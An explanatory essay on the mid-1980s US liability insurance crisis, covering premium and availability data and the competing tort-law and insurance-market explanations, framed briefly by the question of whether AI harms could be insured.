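# The 1980s US liability insurance crisis and the insurability of AI harms

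## How liability insurance works and what happened in 1985 and 1986

During the US liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, the price of liability insurance rose steeply and some buyers could not get it at all. Businesses, doctors, cities and charities buy this insurance to pay people they have injured or whose property they have damaged. Scholars still disagree about what caused the crisis. It also bears on the current question of whether insurers could cover the cost if the law made companies pay for a wide range of harms from artificial intelligence.

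### How a liability insurer works

First-party insurance, such as health or disability insurance, pays for the policyholder's own losses. Liability insurance, a form of third-party insurance, pays what the policyholder owes to people it has harmed. If a badly made kitchen stove explodes and injures the cook, the cook's health insurer pays the hospital. The stove maker's liability insurer defends the maker in court and pays the damages the maker owes the cook. This example comes from *Liability Insurance* (1986), a briefing by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. The briefing examines commercial general liability insurance, the standard business policy of the time, which covered harms ranging from a customer's fall on a wet floor to injuries from products already sold.

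Insurers collect the premium at the start and pay claims later. Liability insurance is long-tail when claims arrive, or insurers pay them, years after the policy is sold. For medical malpractice claims dating from 1976, for example, insurers had paid 11 percent of the expected total after three years and 72 percent after nine. The Insurance Services Office, which collected claims data and drafted standard policies for US insurers, published these figures in 1986, and they survive in the files of the Alaska Legislature.

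In the meantime the insurer invests the premium, and it can charge less if it expects a good return. To pay $1,000 seven years from now, it needs about $583 today if its investments earn 8 percent a year, and about $711 if they earn 5 percent.

Nobody knows the final cost of a long-tail policy when it is sold, so the insurer needs a cushion, called surplus, which is its assets minus its liabilities. Those liabilities include the loss reserve. *Toward a Tax-Based Explanation of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (Logue 1996) defines this reserve as the insurer's own estimate of what it will still have to pay on policies it has sold. If the insurer raises that estimate, its surplus shrinks, even though it has not yet paid anything more.

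A smaller surplus reduces the industry's capacity, the amount of insurance it can sell. Capacity is a multiple of surplus, and both law and prudence limit that multiple, as Abraham explains in *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (1987). Suppose an insurer is at its limit of two dollars of premium for each dollar of surplus. If it loses $10 million of surplus, it has to give up $20 million of premium. It can regain some capacity by buying reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their own risk. Supply and price had long followed what the trade calls the underwriting cycle, in which years of cheap, plentiful cover were followed by years of expensive, scarce cover.

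Large buyers often need more cover than any one insurer will sell them, so they buy it in layers. A company that wants $1 million of cover might buy the first $700,000, called the primary layer, from one insurer and the next $300,000, called excess cover, from another. The excess insurer pays only after the primary layer is used up.

Policies also differ in which year's insurer has to pay. Until 1986 nearly all commercial general liability policies were occurrence policies, which cover harm that occurs during the policy period, whenever the victim makes the claim. A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive during the policy period. Suppose a customer uses a toxic solvent in 1986, falls ill in 1996 and sues the manufacturer. Under an occurrence policy, the manufacturer's 1986 insurer pays, ten years after it set the price. Under claims-made policies, the 1986 insurer owes nothing,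 and the 1996 insurer pays only if the manufacturer still has a policy and that policy covers harm done in 1986.

Even under an occurrence policy, the parties can dispute when a slow disease "occurs". Insurers complained to GAO that some courts had held them liable under every policy in force between the first exposure and the first symptoms. On that reading, a person exposed to a carcinogen for fifteen years could draw on fifteen policies.

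### What the law made businesses pay for

Tort law determines when someone who causes an injury has to pay for it. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, though in a product case the injured person usually still has to show that the product was defective.

From the 1960s to the early 1980s, US courts moved far from negligence towards strict liability for product injuries. Many of the judges and scholars who supported this change relied on the theory of enterprise liability, under which businesses should bear the injury costs of their activities because they can prevent harm and spread its cost. Viscusi and Born (1994), in *The National Implications of Liability Reforms for General Liability and Medical Malpractice*, attribute the wider scope of liability to strict liability, to the growing number of suits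 over product design, and above all to mass claims over toxic substances. These claims could involve exposures from decades earlier. People exposed to asbestos in the 1940s often learned of their injuries only in the 1970s or later, and the harm from DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, became evident only when their children had grown up.

In most states a business could also have to pay for other people's share of an injury. *The Liability Insurance Crisis*, a briefing for Congress (Cohen and Whiteman, 1987), describes the rule of joint and several liability, under which a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of several defendants who were each partly responsible for an accident. That defendant could then try to recover the others' shares from them, but they might have no money.

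### Higher prices

Logue dates the crisis from late 1984 to mid-1986, though buyers were still complaining to Congress in 1987. Insurers wrote $6.5 billion of general liability premiums in 1984, no more than in 1978, according to Insurance Services Office figures in the Alaska Legislature file. Premiums then rose to $11.5 billion in 1985 and $19.4 billion in 1986, according to figures that Viscusi and Born take from a 1991 book by Viscusi.

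Accounts of the crisis often say that general liability premiums rose from $6.5 billion in 1984 to about $19.5 billion in 1987, figures that originally came from A.M. Best, a company that rates insurers. The size of the rise is right, but premiums had almost tripled by 1986, so the dates make it look slower than it was. Born and Viscusi (1998), in *The Distribution of the Insurance Market Effects of Tort Liability Reforms*, write that premiums for general liability and medical malpractice "doubled" from 1984 to 1986, citing the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. Malpractice premiums did roughly double, from $2.4 billion to $4.5 billion, but the two lines combined rose from $8.9 billion to $23.9 billion in the 1994 series, whose year-by-year figures are probably more reliable.

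These figures are all totals that combine price and quantity. Viscusi and Born point out that insurers did not report the two separately. Many buyers got less cover in 1986 than before, so the price of a given amount of cover probably rose by more than the totals did.

The trouble was concentrated in commercial liability, which made up only about 10 percent of property and casualty insurance by Cohen and Whiteman's estimate. Over the same two years, car insurance premiums rose 30 percent and homeowners' premiums 13 percent. Insurers were reporting heavy losses when the increases began. The industry's operating loss, which counts investment income but leaves out capital gains and tax credits, was $3.8 billion in 1984 and $5.4 billion in 1985. General liability results then improved quickly, with insurers' losses falling from $1.17 per dollar of premium in 1985 to 79 cents in 1986.

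Time's March 1986 cover story, *Sorry, Your Policy Is Canceled*, reported that buyers of many kinds of insurance were paying three or four times as much as a year or so earlier. Logue describes premiums rising by hundreds and sometimes thousands of percent within months. The best check on these accounts is GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988), which reports a survey of 250 large organisations and 200 small businesses. The survey found the following increases from 1985 to 1986.

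| Type of cover | Large organisations, median | Large organisations, mean | Small businesses, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary general liability | 54% | 162% | 14% |
| Primary commercial auto | 43% | 82% | 8% |
| Primary directors' and officers' | 43% | 273% | not reported |
| Excess general liability | 214% | 343% | not reported |

For primary cover, the mean increase was far above the median because a minority of buyers, presumably the ones who made the news, faced enormous increases. For excess cover, even the typical large buyer paid about three times the old price. Still, large organisations spent only 0.6 percent of their revenues or budgets on insurance in 1986, up from 0.3 percent the year before. For small businesses, the share rose from 1.0 to 1.2 percent.

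### Missing cover

Abraham writes that in some states, certain kinds of liability insurance were unavailable at any price for months in 1986. The buyers who went without included corporate directors and officers, nurse-midwives, day-care centres, bars and restaurants, and obstetricians in certain kinds of practice. Priest, in *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* (1987), names nurse-midwives, day care and municipalities as the cases where commercial insurers refused to offer any cover.

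But "unavailable" can mean either that insurers refused to quote a price or that the price was too high for buyers to accept. Logue uses it in the second sense for day-care centres, meaning that no insurer offered cover at a price the centres were willing to pay. The difference may not have mattered much to a day-care centre, but it matters for explaining the crisis, because an explanation of high prices does not automatically explain why an insurer would turn away a customer.

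The GAO survey suggests that few ordinary buyers were unable to get cover. Almost all the large organisations that wanted primary general liability, product or car cover found it. Environmental liability was the main exception. In 1985, 21 of the 65 organisations that needed primary environmental cover could not find it, and in 1986, 38 of 69 could not. In October 1987 GAO found only one insurance organisation actively marketing pollution cover. Excess cover also ran short. The share of large organisations that said their excess product liability cover met their needs fell from 86 percent in 1985 to 60 percent in 1986.

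These findings do not refute the reports from midwives and day-care centres. GAO drew its large organisations from a society of corporate risk managers whose members included most of the Fortune 1,000. It warned that its sample would have missed small pockets of badly hit buyers. Only 54 percent of the large organisations and 30 percent of the small businesses replied. Businesses that closed in 1986 because they lacked insurance were also unlikely to have answered the 1987 questionnaire.

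Several states set up programmes to help buyers who could not get coverage find a willing insurer. In Illinois, about 43 percent of applicants eventually received an offer, and GAO calculated that 38 percent of those offers came between three and eleven months after the buyer applied. Officials in the six states GAO studied thought the market was easing by mid-1987, but they still found municipalities and day-care centres hard to insure.

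Some organisations cut back their activities. Viscusi and Born mention closed playgrounds, motels that removed their diving boards, and a temporary shutdown of the Cyclone roller coaster at Coney Island. They also report that almost all firms stopped making vaccines. Priest cites a survey of the 500 largest US corporations in which a quarter had withdrawn products or services in response to liability. Nobody has counted how many activities stopped for lack of insurance and how many stopped because managers feared lawsuits, whether or not they were insured.

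### Less cover for the money

Many buyers who kept their insurance got less cover. The limit on Hartford, Connecticut's cover fell from $31 million to $4 million. In Baton Rouge, Louisiana, the deductible, which the city had to pay before its insurer owed anything, rose from $100,000 in 1985 to $500,000 in 1986. Priest, who took both examples from the Time story, adds that some insurers began counting legal defence costs against the policy's limit, which left less for damages. Of the 92 large organisations in the GAO survey that paid more for primary general liability insurance in 1986, 64 got the same cover as before or less.

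The standard policy also changed. The Insurance Services Office had been working on new forms since the mid-1970s and released them for use in January 1986. By late September, 39 states had approved the whole package. GAO describes three main changes.

The first was a claims-made version of the general liability policy. Each claims-made policy has a retroactive date, and the insurer does not cover harm that occurred before it. Normally this is the first day of the buyer's first claims-made policy, and it stays the same at each renewal. Suppose, though, that the solvent manufacturer switches insurers in 1990, and the new insurer will cover only harm from 1990 onwards. If a customer who used the solvent in 1986 sues in 1996, neither insurer covers the claim. The old insurer had to provide some free protection for late claims, but for no more than five years. To be covered in 1996, the manufacturer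 would have had to buy an unlimited extension from the old insurer, for up to twice its last annual premium. An insurer could also renew a policy but exclude one named product or hazard, which the trade called a laser endorsement.

The new forms also applied an aggregate limit, a ceiling on the insurer's total payments under the policy, to all types of claim. The old form limited the payment for each accident on a business's premises but not the total, so an insurer with a $250,000 limit might pay that sum repeatedly. Third, the new forms excluded most pollution, which most old policies had covered if it was "sudden and accidental". Buyers who wanted some of that cover back had to find an insurer willing to sell it.

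Priest exaggerated in calling the adoption of claims-made policies "now-universal". GAO found no marked increase in these policies between 1985 and 1986. Its survey covered policies that ended in those years, many of which must have started before the new forms came out, so it could have missed a later shift. The survey does show that most of the price increases of 1986 fell on buyers who still had the older occurrence policies.

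The new terms made an insurer's losses easier to predict by leaving more of the risk with the policyholder. GAO warned that an injured person might find it harder to collect than under the old policy if the policyholder had used up its aggregate limit and had neither excess cover nor money of its own.

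## Explanations that blame tort law

George Priest, a law professor at Yale, wrote the best-known account that blames tort law. He began by asking why insurers in 1986 were raising deductibles, excluding risks and turning some customers away. When courts make businesses pay for more injuries, businesses should want more insurance, and insurers should want to sell it. Priest saw no sign that insurance had become much more expensive to administer or that people were getting hurt more often. He wrote that the injury rate had been falling for nearly all products and services.

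A working group set up by the US Attorney General had already offered a simpler explanation in February 1986, blaming the crisis on a growing number of lawsuits, larger awards and uncertain law. Trebilcock's *The Social Insurance-Deterrence Dilemma of Modern North American Tort Law* (1987) repeats the group's main figures. Product liability suits in the federal courts rose from 1,579 in 1974 to 13,554 in 1985, and the average jury award in product cases rose from about $394,000 in 1975 to $1.85 million in 1985. In *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987), Priest replied that such increases were far too small to explain the crisis. Logue quotes his objection that no court statistics came close to matching premiums that had multiplied by four, five, ten or fifteen in a few months. Priest therefore had to explain how a gradual change in the law could break up an insurance market.

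### Insurance for people who already had it

From the 1960s, judges who accepted enterprise liability increasingly treated tort law as a way to insure victims, with the premium included in the price of the product. Priest (1992), in *The Inevitability of Tort Reform*, writes that tort law had hardly changed for about a century before strict liability introduced this idea. Abraham and Sharkey (2024) support this part of his argument, finding that in significant court opinions the availability of insurance has weighed in favour of liability, including in product cases, and its unavailability has weighed against it.

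But Priest argues that most victims already had insurance, because the vast majority of Americans had been covered for health and disability since the 1960s, either privately or by the government. Those without cover were mostly occasional workers and transients, who seldom sued and could not have caused the crisis. So the expansion of liability created little new insurance. It mainly moved existing insurance from first-party to third-party, which Priest thought was worse in three ways.

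One criticism of tort law is that it pays too much. Priest estimates that the average tort payment is 2.6 times the cover a consumer would choose to buy. Tort awards include money for pain and suffering, for example, which ordinary health and disability policies do not pay. Tort law is also expensive to run. Priest puts its administrative costs at 2.75 to 5.75 times those of first-party insurance. A liability insurer may have to argue in court about whose fault an injury was, which a health insurer does not need to establish before paying a hospital bill.

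The third defect, which matters most for the crisis, is that liability insurance is bad at separating high risks from low ones. An insurer that sells accident cover directly to drivers can ask about their age, mileage, past accidents and traffic offences, and charge each group a different price. A car manufacturer that has to compensate injured drivers can do almost none of this, so it charges careful and reckless drivers the same price for the same car, and that price has to cover the average cost of their injuries.

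### How a pool unravels

Adverse selection can occur when a premium reflects the average risk of a pool. The safest members pay more than their own risk warrants, so they may leave, which raises the average risk of those who remain.

Suppose an insurer covers five firms that it cannot tell apart. Their expected losses, meaning the average yearly cost of claims against them, are $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. The insurer charges each firm 1.2 times the pool's average expected loss, which covers claims, expenses and profit. Each firm will pay at most 1.5 times its own expected loss, and above that it prefers to carry the risk itself.

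| Firms in the pool | Average expected loss | Premium | Firms that leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | $60,000 | $72,000 | The $20,000 and $40,000 firms, which would pay at most $30,000 and $60,000 |
| Three | $80,000 | $96,000 | The $60,000 firm, which would pay at most $90,000 |
| Two | $90,000 | $108,000 | None |

The premium has risen by half and three firms have lost their insurance, although no firm has become more dangerous. If the expected losses instead ran from $50,000 to $70,000 in steps of $5,000, the average would still be $60,000 and the premium would still be $72,000, but the safest firm would pay up to $75,000, so no firm would leave. On Priest's account, tort law could therefore do great damage by widening the range of risks within a pool, even if the average risk rose only moderately.

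Priest sees this happening to two kinds of pool, a manufacturer's customers and the firms that buy cover from an insurer. Customers form a pool because the price of the product includes a premium for injuries. If low-risk customers stop buying at the higher price, the manufacturer may have to withdraw the product. Priest thinks this is why a quarter of large corporations had withdrawn products or services. Firms that buy cover could leave their pool by insuring themselves, setting up their own insurance subsidiaries offshore, or joining a mutual group. Priest cites an estimate that small mutual groups already insured 40 percent of doctors in hospitals.

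Priest interprets the new policy terms as attempts to keep the safer firms from leaving. A higher deductible matters little to a firm that rarely has a claim, and a lower limit matters little to a firm that is unlikely to have a huge one. Exclusions work similarly. Suppose that in the example every firm has $20,000 of ordinary losses and the rest comes from toxic waste. If the insurer excludes toxic waste, it can charge each firm $24,000 for the remaining cover, and all five will buy. As a real case, Priest cites cities that had never handled toxic waste and so got better value from a policy that excluded it.

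In Priest's view, an insurer refuses to sell when it cannot find any group of customers with similar enough risks. The simple model does not produce this outcome. In the example, two firms still have insurance, and the riskiest firm will always buy if it is willing to pay more than its own expected loss plus the insurer's markup. Priest's theory therefore explains rising prices and departing customers better than it explains insurers' refusal to quote a price.

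Priest proposed removing insurance as an aim of tort law and leaving only accident prevention. In practice, manufacturers would pay only when they had been negligent. He thought this would also be fairer to the poor. Every customer pays the same premium in the price of a product, but awards for lost income and for pain and suffering tend to be larger when the victim is richer, so poorer customers subsidise richer ones.

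### Unpredictable courts

Kenneth Abraham, another law professor, also held tort law largely responsible, but for a different reason. In his account, insurers no longer trust their estimates of the average risk, whereas Priest's model assumes they know the average but cannot tell which firms are riskier.

Abraham expected some rise in premiums anyway, because inflation, higher incomes and more expensive health care would by themselves have roughly doubled the cost of liability insurance between 1975 and 1984. Losses covered by commercial liability insurance rose 130 percent between 1979 and 1984, while the economy grew by about 50 percent. But he thought the increases of 1985 and 1986 were too big and too sudden to be explained by these trends, even after allowing for the underwriting cycle. He attributed the rest to an extra charge for unpredictability, which insurers added in case their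 liabilities grew in ways they had not foreseen.

Some of his examples come from changes in what businesses were liable for. A few courts, including the New Jersey Supreme Court in a 1982 asbestos case, had held manufacturers liable for failing to warn of dangers that nobody could have known about when they sold the product. An insurer cannot estimate the chance of such a claim by studying what its customer knows, because nobody yet knows about the danger.

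Under joint and several liability, an insurer also had to judge the conduct and finances of other companies that might share the blame, and it might not be able to identify them when it set the premium. Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites, extended liability to companies that had produced the waste or transported it to the site. Abraham worried that courts would apply the same standards to personal injuries. One company's insurer would then have to judge how much waste every other company had left at a site, how poisonous it was and how far it might spread. He thought such liability would very probably be uninsurable.

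Some courts had also begun to award money to people exposed to a danger but not yet ill. These awards had so far covered medical monitoring, but plaintiffs were starting to seek compensation for the risk itself. Far more people are exposed to a chemical than fall ill from it, and they are harder to identify.

The last problem was how courts read the policies. Some courts applied the old cover for "sudden and accidental" pollution to pollution that had leaked out over years, and the disputes over slow diseases were another example. An insurer could rewrite a policy, but it could not be sure that the next court would read the new words as it intended. Roberta Romano, who studied directors' and officers' insurance, blamed such readings for the trouble in that market. Siegelman (2004) reports in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* that she found the law on the most expensive claims against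 directors had not changed much since the 1970s.

Trebilcock, at the University of Toronto, explains why selling more policies does not protect an insurer against this kind of risk. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with an unrelated 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year, it can expect about ten claims and will almost never see more than twenty. If a court decision doubles every firm's chance of a claim, the insurer should expect twenty, and selling another 1,000 policies would add another twenty. These are correlated losses, which affect many policyholders at once because they share a cause. For diseases that appear decades after exposure, the insurer has to guess what the law will be in twenty or thirty years.

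Trebilcock borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between chances people can measure ("risk") and chances they cannot ("uncertainty"). Trebilcock thought courts had made their decisions hard to predict by using tort law both to prevent accidents and to provide social insurance. Neither aim sets a clear limit on liability, so insurers could not tell how far it would go.

Priest did not find legal uncertainty a helpful explanation, because it threatens businesses too and should therefore make them want more insurance, unless something has made insurers worse at bearing the risk than businesses are. Trebilcock's point about correlation is a partial answer. An insurer's advantage comes from combining many unrelated risks, and the insurer loses much of that advantage if one change in the law affects them all.

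The new policy terms do not settle the argument, because a worried insurer would also raise deductibles, lower limits and exclude the risks it least understood. Claims-made policies fit Abraham's account more easily because they shorten the period an insurer has to forecast. Outright refusals also fit it more easily, because an insurer that cannot estimate a loss has no obvious price to quote. Trebilcock also cites a Justice Department finding that insurers' loss ratios had become much more variable in the lines most affected by the crisis. This is some evidence of unpredictability, but the ratios include insurers' own estimates of future claims, so they may partly reflect the insurers' nervousness.

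Abraham admitted that nobody could confirm his theory "without psychoanalyzing those responsible for the actuarial calculations", and that some of the decisions he described might never become mainstream law. In *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis*, he still calls the legal climate the principal long-term cause but insists that no single explanation is enough. His preferred remedy differs from Priest's. He thought judges and juries would find ways around limits on liability until victims had some other source of compensation, such as catastrophic health insurance or broader disability coverage.

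### Could insurers tell the firms apart?

Unravelling requires firms to know their own risk and insurers not to know it. Siegelman repeats an objection that he and Ian Ayres made to Priest in 1989. If the insurer in the example could identify each firm, it would charge the safest $24,000 and the riskiest $120,000, and all five would buy. If the firms knew no more than the insurer, the safe ones would not realise they were overpaying.

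Insurers can learn about risk from a policyholder's past claims. A car manufacturer may be unable to sort its drivers by risk, but its claims record already reflects who buys its cars. Priest could answer that such a record is of little use when claims are rare or arrive twenty years late. But a day-care centre that has never had a serious claim probably knows no more about its risk than its insurer does.

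Priest's theory is more convincing for pollution. A factory may know that its tanks leak when its insurer does not. If courts make insurers pay for slow leaks, the factories with leaking tanks have the most reason to buy insurance. Siegelman finds this plausible, but notes that several insurers wanted to keep selling the old pollution cover. They are unlikely to have wanted this if only the worst risks were buying it.

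He also doubts that spirals of this kind are common in insurance generally. Cautious people may be both safer and keener to buy insurance, in which case the safer customers stay. The growth of self-insurance in the 1980s doesn't confirm Priest's account, because firms would also have left if premiums had risen for some other reason. Confirming it would require evidence that the safer firms left first.

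Hanson and Logue (1990), in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, question whether first-party insurance sorts people by risk better than liability does. Most Americans with private health insurance get it through an employer, at one price for a large group. They found that even insurers that asked about smoking did not ask how much people smoked or what brand. Liability can sort people better in one respect, because the price of a product can include the cost of the injuries it causes. If a can of tuna causes ten cents' worth of injury on average, the manufacturer can add ten cents to its price, and people who eat more tuna pay more. No health insurer is going to track how much tuna people eat.

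Hanson and Logue add that customers are sorted to some extent by the products they buy. Golfers probably have higher incomes than bowlers, for example, so the makers of golf balls and bowling balls face different claims. Tort law also doesn't pay victims in full. A consumer facing a $10,000 injury, with an 80 percent chance of winning a lawsuit that costs $3,000, can expect $5,600 from it. The other $4,400 works like a deductible. They conclude that nobody had the evidence to say which kind of insurance sorts people better.

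This weakens Priest's comparison, but a pool's stability also depends on how easily its members can leave. An employee who dislikes the company health plan may have to change jobs to leave it, whereas a large corporation can insure itself. Liability pools might therefore unravel even if they were no broader than health insurance pools.

### Was the lost cover a bad thing?

Steven Croley and Jon Hanson made a more radical objection in *What Liability Crisis?* (1991). According to Logue, they argued that everything Priest took as evidence of failure was also consistent with an efficient expansion of liability. The argument builds on Hanson's work with Logue. Health insurers do not charge people more for using dangerous products, so people have too little reason to avoid those products. If manufacturers have to pay for injuries, the price of a dangerous product goes up and fewer people buy it.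 Some products may disappear because customers do not want them at a price that includes the cost of injuries, and on this view their withdrawal can be a sign that liability is working.

One reply draws on Priest's estimates. If tort law provides 2.6 times the insurance people want and costs several times as much to run, a product's price may rise by far more than customers gain from greater safety and better compensation. Liability could then drive worthwhile products off the market. Whether it did depends on the product, and a list of withdrawn products is not enough to tell which were worth keeping. The argument is also better at explaining why a manufacturer stopped selling a product than why a midwife could not find an insurer. As Logue notes, neither Priest nor Croley and Hanson explain why the crisis came when it did.

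### Why 1985?

Strict liability had been spreading for about twenty years before the crisis, and insurance had often been cheap during that time. Trebilcock reports that commercial premiums fell in real terms for five consecutive years before 1984. In 1984 they were still 20 percent below their 1978 level, although insurers were paying out record sums.

An insurance pool can unravel suddenly, as Logue acknowledges. If the range of risks in the example widens a little each year while the average stays at $60,000, no firm leaves until the safest firm's expected loss drops below $48,000. But midwives, cities and company directors belonged to different pools and faced different kinds of claim. Priest does not explain why all these pools would start to unravel within about eighteen months.

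Abraham acknowledges the same gap, having found little evidence to explain why insurers lost confidence in 1985 in particular. Reinsurers had cut back late in 1984, partly because American tort law worried them, but he notes that this only raises the question of why they cut back then.

Some evidence suggests that the law's effects were accelerating. A RAND Corporation study described by Trebilcock examined jury awards in San Francisco and in Cook County, Illinois, from 1960 to 1984. Most of the increase in awards came after 1980. In Cook County the average malpractice award, adjusted for inflation, rose from $52,000 to $1,179,000 over the period. But the study covered only two places, and juries decided only the cases that went to trial. Logue cites a study of state courts that found no national explosion in litigation between 1981 and 1984. He adds that the number of million-dollar verdicts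 had grown by a larger percentage earlier, in 1979 for product cases and in 1981 for malpractice, and that neither jump led immediately to a crisis.

Perhaps the costs had been building up without buyers noticing. Viscusi (1991), in *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis*, argues that product liability litigation escalated dramatically, but that interest rates and a shrinking market hid much of the effect in the early 1980s. Abraham similarly suggests that fierce competition delayed the price increases for several years. This is probably the best defence of the tort explanations on timing, though it relies on something other than tort law to explain why the crisis came when it did.

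In *Mercenary, Mendacious Mythology*, Arthur Levine describes how insurers had already declared a product liability crisis in the 1970s, blamed it on strict liability and a litigation explosion, and raised premiums sharply. He emphasises how little data they had. Even if expanding liability caused that crisis too, insurers were selling cheap cover a few years later, while liability was still expanding.

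### Why Canada too?

Canada is a useful comparison because its tort law was much less generous to victims than US law. Judges usually decided cases without juries, and the loser paid most of the winner's legal costs. The courts limited awards for pain and suffering to less than $200,000 and rarely awarded punitive damages. Most provinces, including Ontario, had not adopted strict liability for products. Canadians also had universal health insurance, which gave them less reason to sue for medical bills.

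Yet in a survey of Canadian manufacturers, nearly half reported that their premiums had doubled and their cover had shrunk for 1986. The basic cost of liability insurance for hospitals rose 362 percent in 1985–86, and some bus and transit operators reported increases of 1,000 percent or more. Day-care centres, municipalities and company directors complained in Canada too.

Trebilcock considers four explanations for the Canadian crisis. The cause might lie outside tort law, Canadian and American law might be more alike in practice than on paper, insurers might expect Canadian law to become more American, or the Canadian crisis might have been milder than it looked. He thinks all four have some force but prefers the last three. He rejects the idea that reinsurers confused the two countries, since they already charged different prices for different American states.

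His evidence that the crisis was milder in Canada is that premiums per person started much lower there and rose much less steeply, but he calls these data fragmentary. Fear that Canada would adopt American-style law could explain some of the rise, especially for diseases that take decades to appear, though this is hard to test. Exporters to the United States could already be sued in American courts, and some could not find product cover at any price, but that exposure does not explain the insurance problems of Ontario's day-care centres. Canada is a particular problem for Priest's explanation, because the shift to strict liability that he says broke up the insurance pools had not happened in most of the country. A cause within the insurance market itself could have affected both countries at once.

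## Explanations from the insurance market, and what tort reform changed

### Interest rates

The simplest market explanation is that interest rates fell. A premium only has to cover the discounted cost of a claim, which is the amount that will grow to the full payment by the time it is due. A $100 claim due in eight years requires $46.65 today if investments earn 10 percent a year and $67.68 if they earn 5 percent, so this fall in the rate raises the necessary premium by 45 percent.

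The industry's critics relied heavily on this point. In Cohen and Whiteman's summary, the critics argued that insurers had sold policies far below cost to get money to invest while interest rates were high, then tried to recover their losses too quickly once rates fell. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, writes that the crisis coincided exactly with a trough in this cycle.

Abraham thinks interest rates had a real but limited effect. Interest rates usually fall along with inflation, and lower inflation makes future claims cheaper. Suppose interest falls from 10 to 5 percent while the yearly growth in claim costs falls from 5 percent to zero. To cover an injury that costs $100 at today's prices and is paid for in eight years, an insurer needs $68.92 now before the change and $67.68 after it, so the premium should barely move. Premiums should rise substantially only when the gap between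 interest rates and inflation narrows. After 1983 inflation at first fell faster than interest rates, which widened the gap, so Abraham would have expected premiums to rise once it narrowed again. He estimates that insurers then lost an extra return of three to five percentage points a year over six to eight years. That compounds to between 19 and 48 percent, so he puts the maximum effect at about 50 percent for long-tail insurance.

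GAO found a median increase of 54 percent for primary general liability cover, which is close to Abraham's maximum. But total general liability premiums nearly tripled in two years, and the typical price of excess cover tripled in one year. Interest rates also do not explain why an insurer would refuse to sell, since it could have charged 45 percent more.

### Prices that were too low before

Some of the increase was probably a return to normal. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, compared general liability premiums with later estimates of claim costs. Even after discounting, the industry's margin shrank every year from 1979 to 1984. For 1983 and 1984, premiums did not cover claims and operating expenses.

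Insurers might have charged too little for two reasons. First, the owners of a weak insurer have little to lose if it fails, and state guaranty funds will pay some of its claims, so they may gamble on growing fast by selling cheap policies. Second, an inexperienced insurer may misjudge the risk. In what economists call the winner's curse, the insurer with the lowest estimate tends to win when several bid for the same customer, and its estimate is probably too low even if the bidders are right on average.

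Harrington and Danzon had no prices for comparable policies, so they examined which general liability insurers grew unusually fast from 1980 to 1982 and later had to raise their estimates of those years' claims by unusually large amounts. Insurers that passed a lot of their liability to reinsurers tended to do both, and reinsurance was one way to hide low prices from regulators. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, generally did less of both. Inexperience made no consistent difference. Harrington and Danzon conclude that the evidence fits gambling rather than misjudgement by newcomers. Their model also suggests that sounder insurers would have cut prices to keep customers.

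This evidence is indirect and does not show that most of the underpricing was deliberate. They also found large forecasting errors across the whole industry, so even careful insurers failed to foresee how expensive claims would become.

### Lost capital

Underpriced policies and unexpected claims both use up insurers' surplus. The economists Ralph Winter and Anne Gron built a theory of the underwriting cycle on this fact. In *The Liability Insurance Market*, Winter (1991) argues that uncertainty and unequal information can fully explain the cycle.

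An insurer that loses surplus has to sell less insurance until it replaces the money. It could raise the money from investors, but they know less than its managers about how bad the old claims are, and some of the new money would protect old policyholders, who pay nothing extra for it. Insurers therefore prefer to rebuild surplus from profits, which takes time. Many buyers are reluctant to go without cover. If they cut their purchases by only 2 percent for each 10 percent rise in price, a 10 percent fall in capacity would raise the price by about half. The higher price restores profits and then surplus. Insurers then compete for customers again, and prices fall until the next large loss.

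Gron tested this theory in two 1994 papers. *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets* used industry figures for 1949 to 1990 and found that the gap between premiums and the cost of claims and expenses grew faster when capacity was low. A fall in capacity also led to a wider gap the next year, while a rise generally had no significant effect. *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets* examined four lines of insurance and found that unexpected falls in capacity raised prices and profits.

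The theory explains the crisis itself less well. Cummins and Danzon (1997), in *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*, point out that Gron's results hold for lines that pay claims quickly but not for long-tail lines such as general liability. Winter's own tests support the theory for cycles before 1980 but not for the 1980s.

Cummins and Danzon offer a different account, in which a policy from a weakened insurer is worth less to the buyer because the insurer may fail before it pays. About 10 property and liability insurers a year became insolvent between 1969 and 1983, compared with 32 a year between 1984 and 1990. Using data on individual insurers from 1980 to 1988, Cummins and Danzon found that safer insurers charged more and that prices appeared to fall in response to the losses of the mid-1980s.

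By "price", Cummins and Danzon mean the markup over the discounted cost of expected claims, which is how it could fall while premiums were tripling. If expected claims rise from $100 to $250 and the premium, after expenses, rises from $120 to $275, the premium more than doubles but the markup drops from 20 to 10 percent. For the industry as a whole, the general liability markup was low from 1982 to 1984 and recovered in 1985 and 1986, but only to slightly above its level in more normal years. Cummins and Danzon attribute most of the rise in premiums to higher expected claims, lower interest rates and the recovery of the markup.

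Higher expected claims point to tort law as a cause, if the expectations were reasonable. Most of the increase in insurers' estimates of claims for 1984 to 1986 was reserves for future payments, which could have reflected panic. But in 1987 and 1988 the payments caught up with the reserves, which supports the insurers' complaint that their costs were really rising. It also weakens Abraham's explanation that insurers charged extra for unpredictability, since such a charge should have produced an unusually high markup.

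Outside capital was also easier to get than the shortage theory assumes. Insurers raised record amounts of it in 1985 and 1986. Gron and Lucas, in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, found that insurers generally raise little outside capital compared with what they have lost, but that investors do not react unusually badly when insurers try to raise it.

The evidence of a real shortage is stronger for reinsurance. European reinsurers reduced their American business in late 1984, and Abraham suggests this was partly because the dollar was strong. Lloyd's of London, a main source of reinsurance, had record underwriting losses in 1984 and 1985. *Reinsurance and the Liability Insurance Crisis* (Berger, Cummins and Tennyson, 1992) documents large shocks to the supply of reinsurance in the early 1980s, followed by disruptions to its price and availability. Its analysis of insurers' profits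 supports the view that these problems played an important part in the crisis.

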